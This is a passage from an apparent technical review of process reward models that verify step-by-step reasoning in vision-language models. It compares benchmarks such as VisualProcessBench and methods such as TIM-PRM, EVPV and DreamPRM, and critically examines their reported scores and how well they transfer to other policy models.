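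*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that simple, standard techniques from text models worked well on images, especially for small models, and did better than techniques designed for images.

### Testing whether a verifier finds errors

Best-of-N accuracy depends on the policy model as well as the verifier, and generating the solutions takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues designed VisualProcessBench to avoid both problems by using a fixed set of human-labelled solutions.

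The 2,866 questions come from MMMU, MathVision, MathVerse, DynaMath and WeMath. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QvQ-72B-Preview each wrote more than 800 of the solutions, and InternVL2.5-78B wrote the other 306. Annotators saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the solution. They marked 16,585 steps correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral. Neutral steps contained no reasoning or new information. Annotators could skip questions they didn't understand. Wang and colleagues checked about 10% of each batch and returned batches with mistakes for relabelling.

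The verifier has to judge every step, whereas in earlier text-only tests it only had to find the first error. Wang and colleagues chose this because newer models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the steps after an error can be sound.

Some of the published examples are mislabelled, so even a perfect verifier would lose points on them. In one, a solution wrongly concludes that angle A is 50°, then states without explanation that it is 20°. The annotators marked the second statement correct, presumably because 20° is the right answer, although it contradicts the step before. In another, they marked a step incorrect although it only defines the range of a set of numbers as the maximum minus the minimum.

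### Why lenient models score near 50

The macro-F1 score on VisualProcessBench leaves out neutral steps. Of the remaining steps, 68% are correct, so a model that calls every step correct would be right 68% of the time. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct steps (81) and incorrect steps (0), would be about 41, below the 50 for random guessing.

InternVL2.5-8B has an F1 score of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones, for an average of 48.0. Wang and colleagues attribute this to leniency, since the model approves most steps. But the two F1 scores and the number of steps imply that it rejects about 13% of both correct and incorrect steps, so its rejections are no better than chance.

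The table shows overall scores for several prompted models and trained PRMs:

| Model | Type | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | Prompted | 48.0 |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Prompted | 51.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Prompted | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Prompted | 60.5 |
| BetaPRM | PRM | 60.8 |
| VisualPRM | PRM | 62.0 |
| BayesianPRM | PRM | 62.2 |
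| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Prompted | 62.3 |
| Athena | PRM | 65.9 |
| VRPRM | PRM that writes an assessment first | 69.2 |

BetaPRM comes from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) and BayesianPRM from Qiao and colleagues (October 2026), the most recent of these papers. Both methods account for uncertainty in the scores. Neither scored higher than Athena or VRPRM, which are older, but Qiao and colleagues combine results across the five sources differently from Wang and colleagues, so small differences between papers mean little. In Qiao and colleagues' own comparison, BayesianPRM beat a standard PRM by 2.4 points.

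The comparison also gives PRMs an advantage over prompted models. A PRM outputs a probability, so researchers have to choose a cut-off above which a step counts as correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* tries many cut-offs for each model and keeps the one with the best overall F1 score. Prompted models answer "correct" or "incorrect" and get no such adjustment. The prompted models are also all from 2024 or early 2025, so the table doesn't show whether specialised PRMs still beat the best general models.

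Athena's higher overall score comes from the questions from MMMU, DynaMath and WeMath, where it beat VisualPRM by 10 to 16 points. It scored slightly lower than VisualPRM on the questions from MathVision and MathVerse, which make up 61% of the benchmark.

Another benchmark, ViLBench (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), contains questions chosen because they call for step-by-step feedback. GPT-4o answered only 27.3% correctly with chain-of-thought reasoning. Tu and colleagues used general multimodal models as both outcome and process verifiers on several existing benchmarks, and found that neither type was consistently better. Models that were better at answering questions were not always better at judging solutions. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter PRM on 73,600 examples, and it helped select better solutions from those written by OpenAI's o1.

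### Does better error detection mean better selection?

Among the verifiers that Wang and colleagues tested on both tasks, the two scores rose together. The selection results are averages over seven benchmarks for Best-of-8 with InternVL2.5-8B:

| Verifier | VisualProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted | 48.0 | 33.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B, prompted | 52.6 | 34.2 |
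| VisualPRM, trained on advantage | 55.0 | 37.4 |
| VisualPRM, trained up to the first error | 61.6 | 40.6 |
| VisualPRM, standard version | 62.0 | 41.1 |

This is encouraging, but the three PRMs in the table are versions of one model with closely related training data. A change that improves the labels would probably improve both results, so the table provides little evidence about two PRMs from different projects.

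Athena and VisualPRM come from different projects, and the evidence on which is the better verifier is mixed. Athena scores 3.9 points higher on VisualProcessBench. With InternVL2.5-8B, it has a slightly larger lead over majority voting but two points lower accuracy. The two verifiers ranked different sets of solutions, so neither of these last two results shows which verifier is better.

There is also reason to expect that a verifier could be good at selecting solutions but poor at detecting errors, because detection depends on the cut-off, while selection depends only on how solutions rank. Suppose a verifier gives every correct step 0.95 and every incorrect step 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would approve every step and get a macro-F1 of 41 on VisualProcessBench. But if solutions were ranked by their lowest step score, any flawless solution would still rank above any flawed one.

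Conversely, a verifier that catches every arithmetic slip but doesn't notice when a figure has been misread would do well on a test in which most errors are arithmetic. But if a policy model gets the triangle problem wrong mainly by reading 10 as the length of BC, the same verifier would give those wrong solutions high scores.

VisualPRM's Best-of-8 results also depend on how its step scores are combined. Switching from the mean to the maximum lowered its average by 5.2 points, about twice its lead over majority voting. This choice doesn't affect VisualProcessBench scores, because each step is judged separately there.

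About 89% of the solutions in VisualProcessBench come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QvQ, which wrote none of VisualPRM's training solutions. A verifier could be better or worse at judging these than solutions from the policy model it was trained on. A better test would have several independently trained PRMs rank the same solutions from one policy model, with human labels on the steps.

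## Can a verifier tell a misread image from a faulty deduction?

Most multimodal PRMs can't tell a misread image from a faulty deduction, because they output a single score per step. If the step "BC = 10" in the triangle solution scores 0.3, the verifier may have detected the conflict with the figure, judged the logic faulty, or misread the figure. High scores are just as ambiguous. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows VisualPRM approving a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that does not exist in the image.

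A program that only ranks solutions doesn't need the reason for a step's low score, as long as the score is right. But the score can be wrong when the verifier and the policy model misread the same detail. If both read the length of BC as 10 instead of 8, the verifier will approve the wrong solution and mark down a correct one that uses 8, and checking the algebra more carefully won't prevent this.

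Wang, Guan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the incorrect steps in VisualProcessBench into five types of error, and people reviewed some of its decisions. Misreading the image was the most common type, ahead of errors in logic, calculation and knowledge.

### Which mistakes VisualPRM makes

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TIM-PRM*, sampled 50 cases from VisualProcessBench in which VisualPRM had misjudged a step, and inspected them by hand. After they removed steps with faulty human labels, 57 misjudged steps remained:

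| VisualPRM's mistake | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a misreading of the image | 20 | 35% |
| Gave a valid first step a low score | 19 | 33% |
| Missed a wrong fact or formula | 8 | 14% |
| Gave a valid last step a low score | 6 | 11% |
| Other | 4 | 7% |

Missed misreadings are the largest group, although with so few steps their true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

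Low scores for valid first and last steps make up 44% of the mistakes and probably have little to do with vision. Kuang and colleagues attribute these scores to the Monte Carlo labels, which can undervalue sound opening steps on hard questions. The letter example from VisualPRM400K had very low estimates for both its first and last steps. Better visual perception alone would therefore fix only about a third of these mistakes.

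### Asking open questions about the image

Kuang and colleagues argue that verifiers tend to accept claims they have just read. Reading "the graph is a parabola" makes a verifier more likely to accept that description, whatever the image shows. Their verifier, TIM-PRM, can instead send an open question, such as "What is the shape of the graph?", to a second model that receives the image but not the solution. TIM-PRM then compares the answer with the step it is checking.

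In one example, a solution step adds up a product's sales from a heat map. TIM-PRM queries the product's sales in each of four stores and gets 119, 177, 116 and 159. It sums these to 571, which matches the solution, and marks the step correct.

The second model is Qwen3-VL-30B, which also wrote the checks used to train TIM-PRM. Kuang and colleagues started with about 20,000 solutions from VisualPRM400K and kept the roughly 13,000 on which Qwen's verdicts agreed with the Monte Carlo labels. They also gave solutions with errors more weight in training. For the 2-billion-parameter version, raising this weight from 1 to 10 increased macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench from 56.7 to 60.3.

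| Verifier | All steps, macro-F1 | Finding the first error, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | 55.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, prompted | 51.1 | 6.0 |
| TIM-PRM-2B | 60.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 61.1 | 17.2 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |

The larger TIM-PRM beats its untrained base model by only 0.6 points at judging steps overall. It is clearly better at locating the first error, but its F1 of 26.4 is still low. Its lead over VisualPRM is also doubtful, because VisualPRM's published macro-F1 is 62.0. Kuang and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct instead of leaving them out, which may explain part of the difference.

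It is unclear how much the questions contribute. With answers from Qwen3-VL-2B instead of the 30-billion-parameter model, TIM-PRM-2B still scored 58.6, so most of its improvement over the base model didn't depend on a second model with better vision. Answers from the 8-billion-parameter model led to a slightly higher score than those from the 30-billion one (60.7 against 60.3). TIM-PRM-8B generated questions for only 20% of incorrect steps, roughly the same share as for correct ones, and evaluated the rest without them. Kuang and colleagues didn't test whether the method improves Best-of-N.

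### Training on labelled misreadings

A less resource-intensive approach is to train the verifier on more misreadings. Ong and colleagues could test this directly because 86% of the errors labelled in their training data are perception errors. They trained one pair of verifiers with these perception labels and another pair without them.

PerceptionProcessBench, built to measure the effect, contains 1,000 correct and 1,000 faulty image descriptions. The correct ones come from PuzzleVQA, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, and GPT-4.1 produced the faulty ones by changing one small detail in each correct description.

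| Version | 3 billion parameters, F1 | 7 billion parameters, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no PRM training | 46.8 | 56.3 |
| PRM trained without perception labels | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| PRM trained with perception labels | 66.8 | 70.3 |

A model that calls every description correct scores 33.3, with an F1 of 66.7 on the correct half and 0 on the faulty half. PRM training without perception labels therefore made the models worse at this task. Ong and colleagues explain that these verifiers never saw a description marked wrong, so they learned to accept all of them.

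Even with the labels, the verifiers are far from reliable. The test also resembles their training data, which is mostly pattern puzzles, so they could perform quite differently on geometry figures or charts.

The labels also helped with choosing answers. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks, first for the 3-billion-parameter PRM and then for the 7-billion one. These figures come from a single training set, so some differ slightly from the earlier one-shot results, which use the better of two training sets for each benchmark.

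| Policy model | Majority vote | With perception labels | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.5 | 53.4 / 54.0 | 51.1 / 51.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 53.2 | 54.4 / 55.6 | 51.4 / 52.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 59.7 | 59.7 / 59.2 | 58.0 / 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | – | 63.3 / 63.5 | 62.6 / 62.9 |

Without perception labels, the verifiers did worse than majority voting in every comparison. The loss was 2 to 3 points for the two smaller policy models and less for the larger ones. Ong and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the larger models' better perception. But leaving out perception errors also removed most of the errors from the training data, so some of the loss may come from having so few examples of bad steps.

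*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* reports a similar test in which URSA's verifier was trained without the inserted misreadings. Its score on MathVista's geometry problems dropped 4 points, to below majority voting, though that is only about eight questions. The losses were smaller on MathVerse (55.0 to 53.9) and MathVision (35.1 to 34.5), both with 32 solutions per problem.

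This test has a similar weakness, since it removed 302,000 of about 1.1 million training samples. A fairer comparison would have replaced them with the same number of ordinary samples. Still, both projects found that verifiers choose better answers when their training data includes misreadings.

### Checking claims against a list of facts

A verifier trained on misreadings still gives only one score per step. Wang, Guan and colleagues check the reading separately, in a method called Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV). It works as follows:

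1. The policy model writes its solution and states, for each step, the visual fact the step relies on, or "null" if there is none. These claims form a checklist.
2. Another model, the extractor, reads the image once and lists the facts it finds, such as lengths, right angles and how shapes fit together. It gives each fact a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A program compares each claim j with this list and gives it a support score pⱼ. A number within 15% of the listed value gets the confidence of the matching fact. A clear claim with no matching fact gets 0, and one the program can't interpret gets 0.5.
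4. The program combines the M support scores into a reliability score r for the whole solution.
5. If r is low, the program moves the PRM's scores for all steps with visual claims towards 0.5, the neutral value.

The reliability score is a geometric mean, with a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of 0:

r = exp[(1/M) × Σ ln(pⱼ + 0.000001)]

A single unsupported claim is enough to bring r close to 0. The program then computes a gate, α, and uses it to adjust the PRM's score u for each visual step:

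α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

adjusted score = 0.5 + α(u − 0.5)

Suppose the extractor lists AB = 6 and AC = 10 for the triangle, each with confidence 0.95. A wrong solution states the area formula, reads AB = 6, reads BC = 10 and concludes that the area is 30. The PRM misses the error and scores all four steps 0.90. The claim about AB gets 0.95, but the claim about BC gets 0 because the list has no length for BC. This makes r about 0.001 and α about 0.007, which lowers the scores of both reading steps to 0.50. The solution's score, the geometric mean of its step scores, falls from 0.90 to 0.67.

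A correct solution states that AB = 6 and AC = 10, so its r is 0.95 and its α is 0.99. If the PRM gave each step 0.85, the solution's score stays at about 0.85. The PRM alone would pick the wrong solution, but with the gate the correct one scores higher.

The gate can also do harm, because it moves both high and low scores towards neutral. It helps when the PRM has scored a misreading too high, but it partly cancels the penalty when the PRM has correctly scored one low. If the PRM had given the misread "BC = 10" a score of 0.10, the wrong solution would have scored 0.52 without the gate and 0.67 with it.

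### Does the list improve verification?

Wang, Guan and colleagues trained their own PRM for this method, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and used it to choose among eight solutions from three InternVL2.5 models. These are averages of the scores they list for six benchmarks:

| Policy model | Single solution | VisualPRM | EVPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 41.1 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
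| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.5 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

The paper's overall scores for EVPV and VisualPRM are 41.7 and 41.4 with the smallest model, 46.8 and 45.8 with the middle one, and 55.2 and 50.7 with the largest. They don't match the individual scores, apparently because they are averages over different sets of benchmarks.

Even the corrected comparison may not be fair. The paper reports the same overall gains for VisualPRM as its creators published, so the two verifiers almost certainly ranked different solutions. Prompting the policy model to describe the image may have improved the solutions before any verifier scored them. The paper also includes no comparison with majority voting.

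The results are also mixed across benchmarks. With the 8-billion-parameter policy model, EVPV beat VisualPRM by 7.8 points on MathVista but lost by 6.3 points on the vision-only version of MathVerse. That version puts the question in the image, so one would expect a method for catching misreadings to do well there.

On VisualProcessBench, EVPV's macro-F1 was 67.5. It fell to 62.1 without the extracted facts, and to 63.4 when an ordinary caption replaced them. The gate can't explain these differences, because it never moves a score across 0.5, the cut-off for calling a step correct. The improvement must come from giving the PRM the list of facts to read. (The paper does report changes of up to 0.7 points when the gate's threshold varies, which its formulas don't explain.)

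The list also helped general models that judged steps without PRM training. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 67.1 to 68.6, and Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.5 to 65.5. Qwen3-VL-235B benefited from this separate reading of the image even though it had written the extractor's training examples, with the correct solutions to guide it.

To test how much the facts matter, Wang, Guan and colleagues randomly changed a growing share of the facts' details while keeping everything else the same. Macro-F1 fell steadily for every model they tested, though only slightly at first. This is good evidence that the models use the content of the list and don't merely benefit from a longer prompt, but it is weak evidence about the gate, for the same reason as before.

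### When the list is wrong

Human annotators checked the extractor's lists for 534 questions. The images supported 82% of the listed facts, and the lists contained 92% of the facts needed to solve the problems. The extractor was least accurate on relations such as "perpendicular", where the images supported 74%.

These error rates matter because the gate is so sensitive that one missing reading brings r close to 0 and makes every visual step neutral. If a correct solution relies on four readings, and each has a 92% chance of being on the list, at least one will be missing almost 30% of the time. The effect is smaller when all eight solutions rely on the same missing fact, because their scores all fall by about the same amount.

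An incorrect fact is worse than a missing one. If the extractor lists BC = 10, the misreading in the wrong solution gets full support, while the correct claim that AC = 10 gets none. The extractor and the PRM are both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they may well misread the same figures. The 15% tolerance also lets small misreadings through, such as 9 where the image shows 10.

In another test, deleting facts from the list reduced macro-F1 to 35.8, far below the 62.1 with no list. The PRM probably treats a claim as false when the list doesn't mention it. This is a concern because the extractor may miss facts in images unlike the geometry figures and tables it was trained on.

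The method also relies on the policy model to declare when it uses the image, and steps that lack a needed declaration bypass the gate. In an audit of 1,780 steps, the policy models omitted the declaration in 5.9% of the steps that needed one, with rates of 10.6% for InternVL2.5-8B and 1.2% for the 38-billion-parameter model.

*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal computations, rather than the model's own account, to calculate how much each step depends on the image, then groups the steps into perception and reasoning. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) gives a strong reasoning model only the written description of an image and attributes any wrong answer to the description. Both methods provide rewards for training, but the second needs the correct answer, so a verifier couldn't use it directly at test time.

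### Separate judges for seeing and reasoning

*A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) uses three judges for each step. One checks the step against the image, another checks its logic, and the third its relevance to the question. A formula then moves each judge's score partway towards the others. The program accepts the step only if the adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and differ from their mean by less than 0.1 on average.

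For example, suppose the visual judge gives 0.9, the logical judge 0.2 and the relevance judge 0.9. The average is 0.67, which would pass on its own. But the program rejects the step because the adjusted scores, about 0.79, 0.49 and 0.75, have an average distance of 0.13 from their mean. The separate scores show that the problem is in the logic, not the reading of the image.

With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on all six benchmarks, by 2.4 to 22.2 points. The main results don't include majority voting, and the method took 3.8 times as long as the model alone. All three judges are also Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with different prompts. If the model misreads a figure when it writes a solution, its visual judge may well make the same mistake, and the other two judges would be unlikely to disagree.

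### Regenerating from the misreading

Perceval, the PRM from *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, checks only claims about the image and returns the exact words that are wrong. It learned this from Qwen2.5-VL responses in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked the misreadings.

At test time, a program cuts the response just before the first wrong claim, and the policy model continues from there. This repeats until Perceval finds no more errors or reaches a limit. In the triangle problem, the program would keep the area formula and AB = 6 but remove "BC = 10", so the policy model would have to read that part of the figure again.

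The researchers compared this regeneration method with majority voting, using a 3-billion-parameter policy model and up to 16 rounds or samples. On V* Bench, the test of small visual details, regeneration scored 89.5 and voting 85.9. On BLINK, a broader test of visual perception, the scores were 49.5 and 48.4. Adding a short explanation of the error before the policy model continued didn't help further.

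V* Bench has only 191 images, so the lead there is about seven questions. Perceval's training data also came mainly from similar visual search tasks. But voting didn't improve between 8 and 16 samples, while regeneration gained another 1.6 points. This makes sense if the policy model usually misreads the same detail, because extra votes only repeat the mistake. Perceval can't catch a faulty deduction from a correct reading, so it would need a second verifier for problems with difficult reasoning.

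### Written explanations and the final vote

A generative verifier can state whether it rejected a step for misreading the image or for a faulty deduction. *Auditable Step Verification for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ghasemlou, 2026) trained one, VisualSPARK, on steps with Monte Carlo labels. It writes a rationale that a person can inspect, then a verdict of correct or incorrect. Its macro-F1 was 81.3, probably measured on labels like those in its training data, so the score isn't comparable with results on VisualProcessBench.

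Despite this high score, VisualSPARK didn't improve on majority voting. On 7,980 problems, a vote weighted by its scores was 5.26 points more accurate than a single solution, which was 98.6% of the gain from an unweighted vote. Always choosing the best of eight solutions would have gained 25.57 points, so a verifier had plenty of room to help.

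## What counts as out of distribution, and does a verifier work on another model's solutions?

Material is *out of distribution* for a verifier when it differs systematically from the verifier's training data. Researchers use the phrase for different kinds of change, such as a new policy model, a new subject or a new kind of image, and a verifier can handle one and fail on another. A change of policy model, or generator shift, is the easiest to test, because researchers can keep the same benchmarks and have a different model write the solutions.

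### What a fair test needs

A fair test of transfer meets four conditions:

1. The researchers state what differs between the training and test data, and preferably change one thing at a time. If the policy model and the subject both change, a poor result could come from either.
2. The test questions and images don't appear in the training data. A verifier that has learned the answer to a question can pick the right solution no matter which model wrote it.
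3. The comparison includes majority voting over the same solutions, since policy models differ in how much they gain from voting.
4. The researchers also test the verifier on its original policy model, using the same benchmarks. Without that figure, a lead of two points over voting could be the verifier's full ability or a third of it.

Overlap is hard to rule out because benchmarks and training sets often draw on the same sources. *DreamPRM* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier on 15 datasets, including Geometry3K and FigureQA, and tested it on MathVista. Most of MathVista's questions come from existing datasets, including those two. The training and test questions may still differ, but the figures are of the same kind.

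### Why the order of scores matters most

Suppose a verifier scores a correct solution to the triangle problem 0.90 and a wrong one 0.60. Another policy model then writes the same two solutions in an unfamiliar style, and the verifier's scores drop to 0.50 and 0.20. Best-of-N still picks the correct solution. But a program that accepts any solution scoring above 0.70 now rejects both, although it would have accepted the correct one in the original style.

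Best-of-N only compares solutions to the same question, so a verifier could lower every score by 0.40 on geometry questions and by 0.10 on chart questions without changing which solutions it picks. This makes generator shift less of a problem, because all N solutions usually come from one policy model and share its style, so a penalty for that style largely cancels out. The penalty wouldn't cancel if a program pooled solutions from a familiar and an unfamiliar model, and the unfamiliar model's correct solutions could then lose to the familiar model's wrong ones.

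The verifier's choice can change when the shift affects some candidates' scores more than others. If only the correct solution uses unfamiliar notation and its score falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the verifier picks the wrong solution, which scores 0.60.

Even a uniform shift in *step* scores can change the choice under some aggregation rules. When a program sums log-odds, for example, a solution with eight steps scored 0.70 beats one with four steps scored 0.80 (6.8 against 5.5). If an unfamiliar style lowers the log-odds of every step by 0.5, the step scores fall to 0.59 and 0.71 and the sums to 2.8 and 3.5. The shorter solution now wins, because the reduction applies eight times to the longer one and only four times to the shorter. Something like this may have happened to the *MM-PRM* verifier, which did worse than random under three rules when it scored solutions from the standard InternVL2.5-8B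 instead of its own policy model. The mean and the minimum don't have this problem when every step shifts in the same way.

Methods that act on a fixed cut-off, for example by rewriting any step the verifier judges wrong, are more sensitive to a change of policy model. Anyone making that change should set the cut-off again using the new model's solutions.

### URSA's verifier on two other models

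The URSA verifier was trained mostly on solutions by URSA-8B. *URSA* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, also tested it on other models' solutions. In the paper's later version, the verifier chose among 32 solutions per problem from AtomThink-EMOVA, another open model for multimodal mathematics. The last column of the table shows the verifier's lead over voting when the 32 solutions came from URSA-8B instead.

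| Benchmark | Majority vote | URSA verifier | Lead | Lead on URSA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 47.3 | 49.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| MathVista, geometry problems | 79.0 | 81.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| MathVision | 28.0 | 31.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The average lead is 2.4 points on AtomThink-EMOVA and 2.7 on URSA-8B, so nearly all of the benefit carried over to AtomThink-EMOVA. The individual differences are less reliable, especially on the small set of geometry problems.

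The first version of the paper, from January 2025, used a different model, MultiMath-7B. According to its abstract, the verifier has "excellent out-of-distribution (OOD) verifying capabilities". The verifier beat majority voting at every sample size from 4 to 64, by 1.4 to 3.0 points. With 32 solutions, it scored 33.2 on MathVerse against 30.2 for voting, and 70.7 on the MathVista geometry problems against 68.7.

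But only the policy model was out of distribution. The problems were still mathematics problems from the same two benchmarks that Luo and colleagues used to test the verifier on its own policy model. The results are therefore evidence about how the verifier handles new policy models, but not about how it handles charts, photographs or science questions.

The change of solver was also fairly small. Luo and colleagues picked MultiMath-7B because it was relatively stable at writing step-by-step solutions. They had also trained URSA's policy model partly on reformatted solutions from MultiMath-300K, a dataset that MultiMath-7B's developers created for their own model, so the two solvers had learned from some of the same material.

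This experiment also shows that gains over pass@1 are a poor measure of transfer, because they depend on how often the policy model produces a correct solution for the verifier to find. On MathVerse with 64 solutions per problem, the verifier improved URSA's policy model by 9.1 points and MultiMath-7B by only 5.3, over 40% less. But the figures in the paper imply that at least one of the 64 solutions was right on about 80% of the problems for URSA's model and on only 44% for MultiMath-7B. The verifier achieved 27% of the possible improvement for URSA's model and 33% for MultiMath-7B, so by that measure it worked at least as well on MultiMath-7B's solutions.

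### VisualPRM on MiniCPM and Qwen

VisualPRM learned only from solutions by InternVL2.5 models. Wang and colleagues used it on MiniCPM-V2.6, an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer, and raised its average on seven benchmarks by 8.0 points over pass@1 with eight solutions. They also report majority voting and their outcome verifier for this model:

| N | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | VisualPRM | Lead over vote | Same lead on InternVL2.5-8B |
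|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.5 | 33.2 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 128 | 29.5 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 40.4 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

VisualPRM's lead over voting was therefore larger on the unfamiliar model than on the familiar one. With eight solutions, it was ahead on all seven benchmarks, by 1.2 points on DynaMath and as much as 8.4 on WeMath. This is the clearest evidence here that a multimodal PRM can work on another model's solutions, because it includes both a vote over the same solutions and a comparison with the original policy model.

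This doesn't mean VisualPRM judges MiniCPM's solutions better than InternVL's. Voting helped MiniCPM less (3.7 points against 6.0 for InternVL2.5-8B), which left a verifier more room to improve its score. MiniCPM is also the weaker model, and its mistakes may be easier to spot.

Step labels don't seem essential for this kind of transfer. With eight solutions, the outcome verifier beat voting by 2.6 points on MiniCPM and by 0.9 on InternVL2.5-8B.

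The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is weaker. VisualPRM raised the model's average by 3.7 points, from 41.4 to 45.1, and improved its score on all seven benchmarks. Wang and colleagues don't report majority voting for this model, but in the Athena experiments, voting among eight of its solutions raised the average by 3.3 points. If voting would have helped as much on the solutions VisualPRM ranked, the verifier added less than half a point over voting.

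Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stronger baseline doesn't by itself explain its smaller gain, because VisualPRM added about 6 points to both InternVL2.5-38B and InternVL2.5-78B, which started from higher averages than Qwen. The smaller gain could reflect some loss from generator shift or a difference in how much the models gain from sampling, but we can't separate the two without voting results for all of the models.

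### A verifier that runs code

*Agent0-VL* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to act as both solver and verifier. As a verifier, the model gives each step a score from −1 to 1, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a written critique. It can also check steps by running code, for example to repeat a calculation.

To see whether the verifier was useful on its own, they had it choose among eight solutions from each of five other models. The averages cover six benchmarks of mathematics, charts and visual illusions:

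| Policy model | Single solution | Agent0-VL as verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.0 | 53.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 | 62.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.4 | 69.1 | 4.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 53.0 | 57.2 | 4.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 58.2 | 61.8 | 3.6 |

The paper labels the last model InternVL2.5-8B as well, but the scores match those it gives elsewhere for InternVL3-8B. The paper's headline gain of 7.3% is relative to the starting scores, and the average gain is 4.1 percentage points.

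The InternVL rows test transfer better than the Qwen rows, because Agent0-VL's 7-billion-parameter version started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B helped write its first training examples. The gains are about the same for both families, which suggests that the verifier's connection to Qwen matters little. But the paper gives no majority-voting scores for comparison.

The 7-billion-parameter Agent0-VL averages 66.3 on these six benchmarks when it solves the problems itself. Four of the five policy models score lower than this even with Agent0-VL as their verifier, so for those four it would be better to let Agent0-VL answer the question. The fifth, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reaches 69.1 with the verifier. A verifier that improves a solver stronger than itself is more useful but harder to build, because it has to judge solutions to problems it may not be able to solve.

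### Much stronger policy models

Cao and colleagues tested this with a very small verifier. DreamPRM has 2 billion parameters, and their main policy model was an 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5. They then used the same verifier on two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. These are its MathVista scores for different numbers of solutions:

| Policy model | Single solution | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Gain with 8 |
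|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 65.4 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 2.9 |
| o4-mini | 80.6 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 4.6 |

The strongest model, o4-mini, gained the most. When the verifier chose among eight solutions, o4-mini's error rate fell from 19.4% to 14.8%, a reduction of almost a quarter. Picking at random would on average do no better than a single solution, so the verifier can rank o4-mini's solutions to some extent, even though o4-mini is far better at solving the problems.

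Majority voting might have done just as well. Cao and colleagues report it only for the InternVL model, where it scored 67.1 and DreamPRM scored 68.9. The format of the solutions also made the transfer easier. Every policy model was prompted to restate the question, gather evidence from the image, identify background knowledge, reason and then conclude, so the verifier always received five steps in a familiar order. The fixed number of steps also keeps solution length from affecting DreamPRM's score, which is a sum of log-odds.

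A later experiment does include voting. Cao and Xie (2025), in *DreamPRM-1.5*, had GPT-5-mini write eight solutions to each question in the validation set of MMMU, the university-level benchmark, and compared several ways of choosing among them:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single solution | 80.0 |
| Majority vote | 81.4 |
| PRM trained without selecting or weighting examples | 79.1 |
| VisualPRM | 80.5 |
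| DreamPRM | 81.2 |
| DreamPRM-1.5, larger training set | 83.6 |
| DreamPRM-1.5, smaller training set | 84.6 |

The two older verifiers did slightly worse than voting, and the PRM trained without selecting examples did worse than a single solution. On the same benchmark, MMMU, VisualPRM with eight solutions beat voting by 5.0 points when the policy model was MiniCPM-V2.6 and by 2.2 points when it was InternVL2.5-8B, but did 0.9 points worse than voting when it was GPT-5-mini.

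The cause may be GPT-5-mini's strength rather than its unfamiliar style. Even among the InternVL2.5 models, VisualPRM's gain over pass@1 on MMMU fell from 4.0 points with the 8B model to 0.7 with the 78B model. A strong model already solves the easier questions, so its remaining mistakes are probably subtler, and an 8B verifier may lack the knowledge to detect them.

DreamPRM-1.5 did better, beating the vote by 3.2 points, or about 29 of the 900 questions. But its training used performance on MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark built from MMMU questions, to set how much weight each training example received. This gave it an advantage, because training involved the same subjects and question format as the test and may have included some of the same questions.

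Cao and Xie set the weights using one half of the MMMU validation set and tested the verifier on the other half, where it scored 83.8. Setting the weights on the test questions themselves raised the score by 4.9 points to 88.7, even though the verifier never trained on those questions in the ordinary way. Any questions shared between MMMU-Pro and the validation set could therefore inflate the result. But the score of 83.8 came from separate halves and is close to the headline figure, so shared questions probably don't account for most of the gain.

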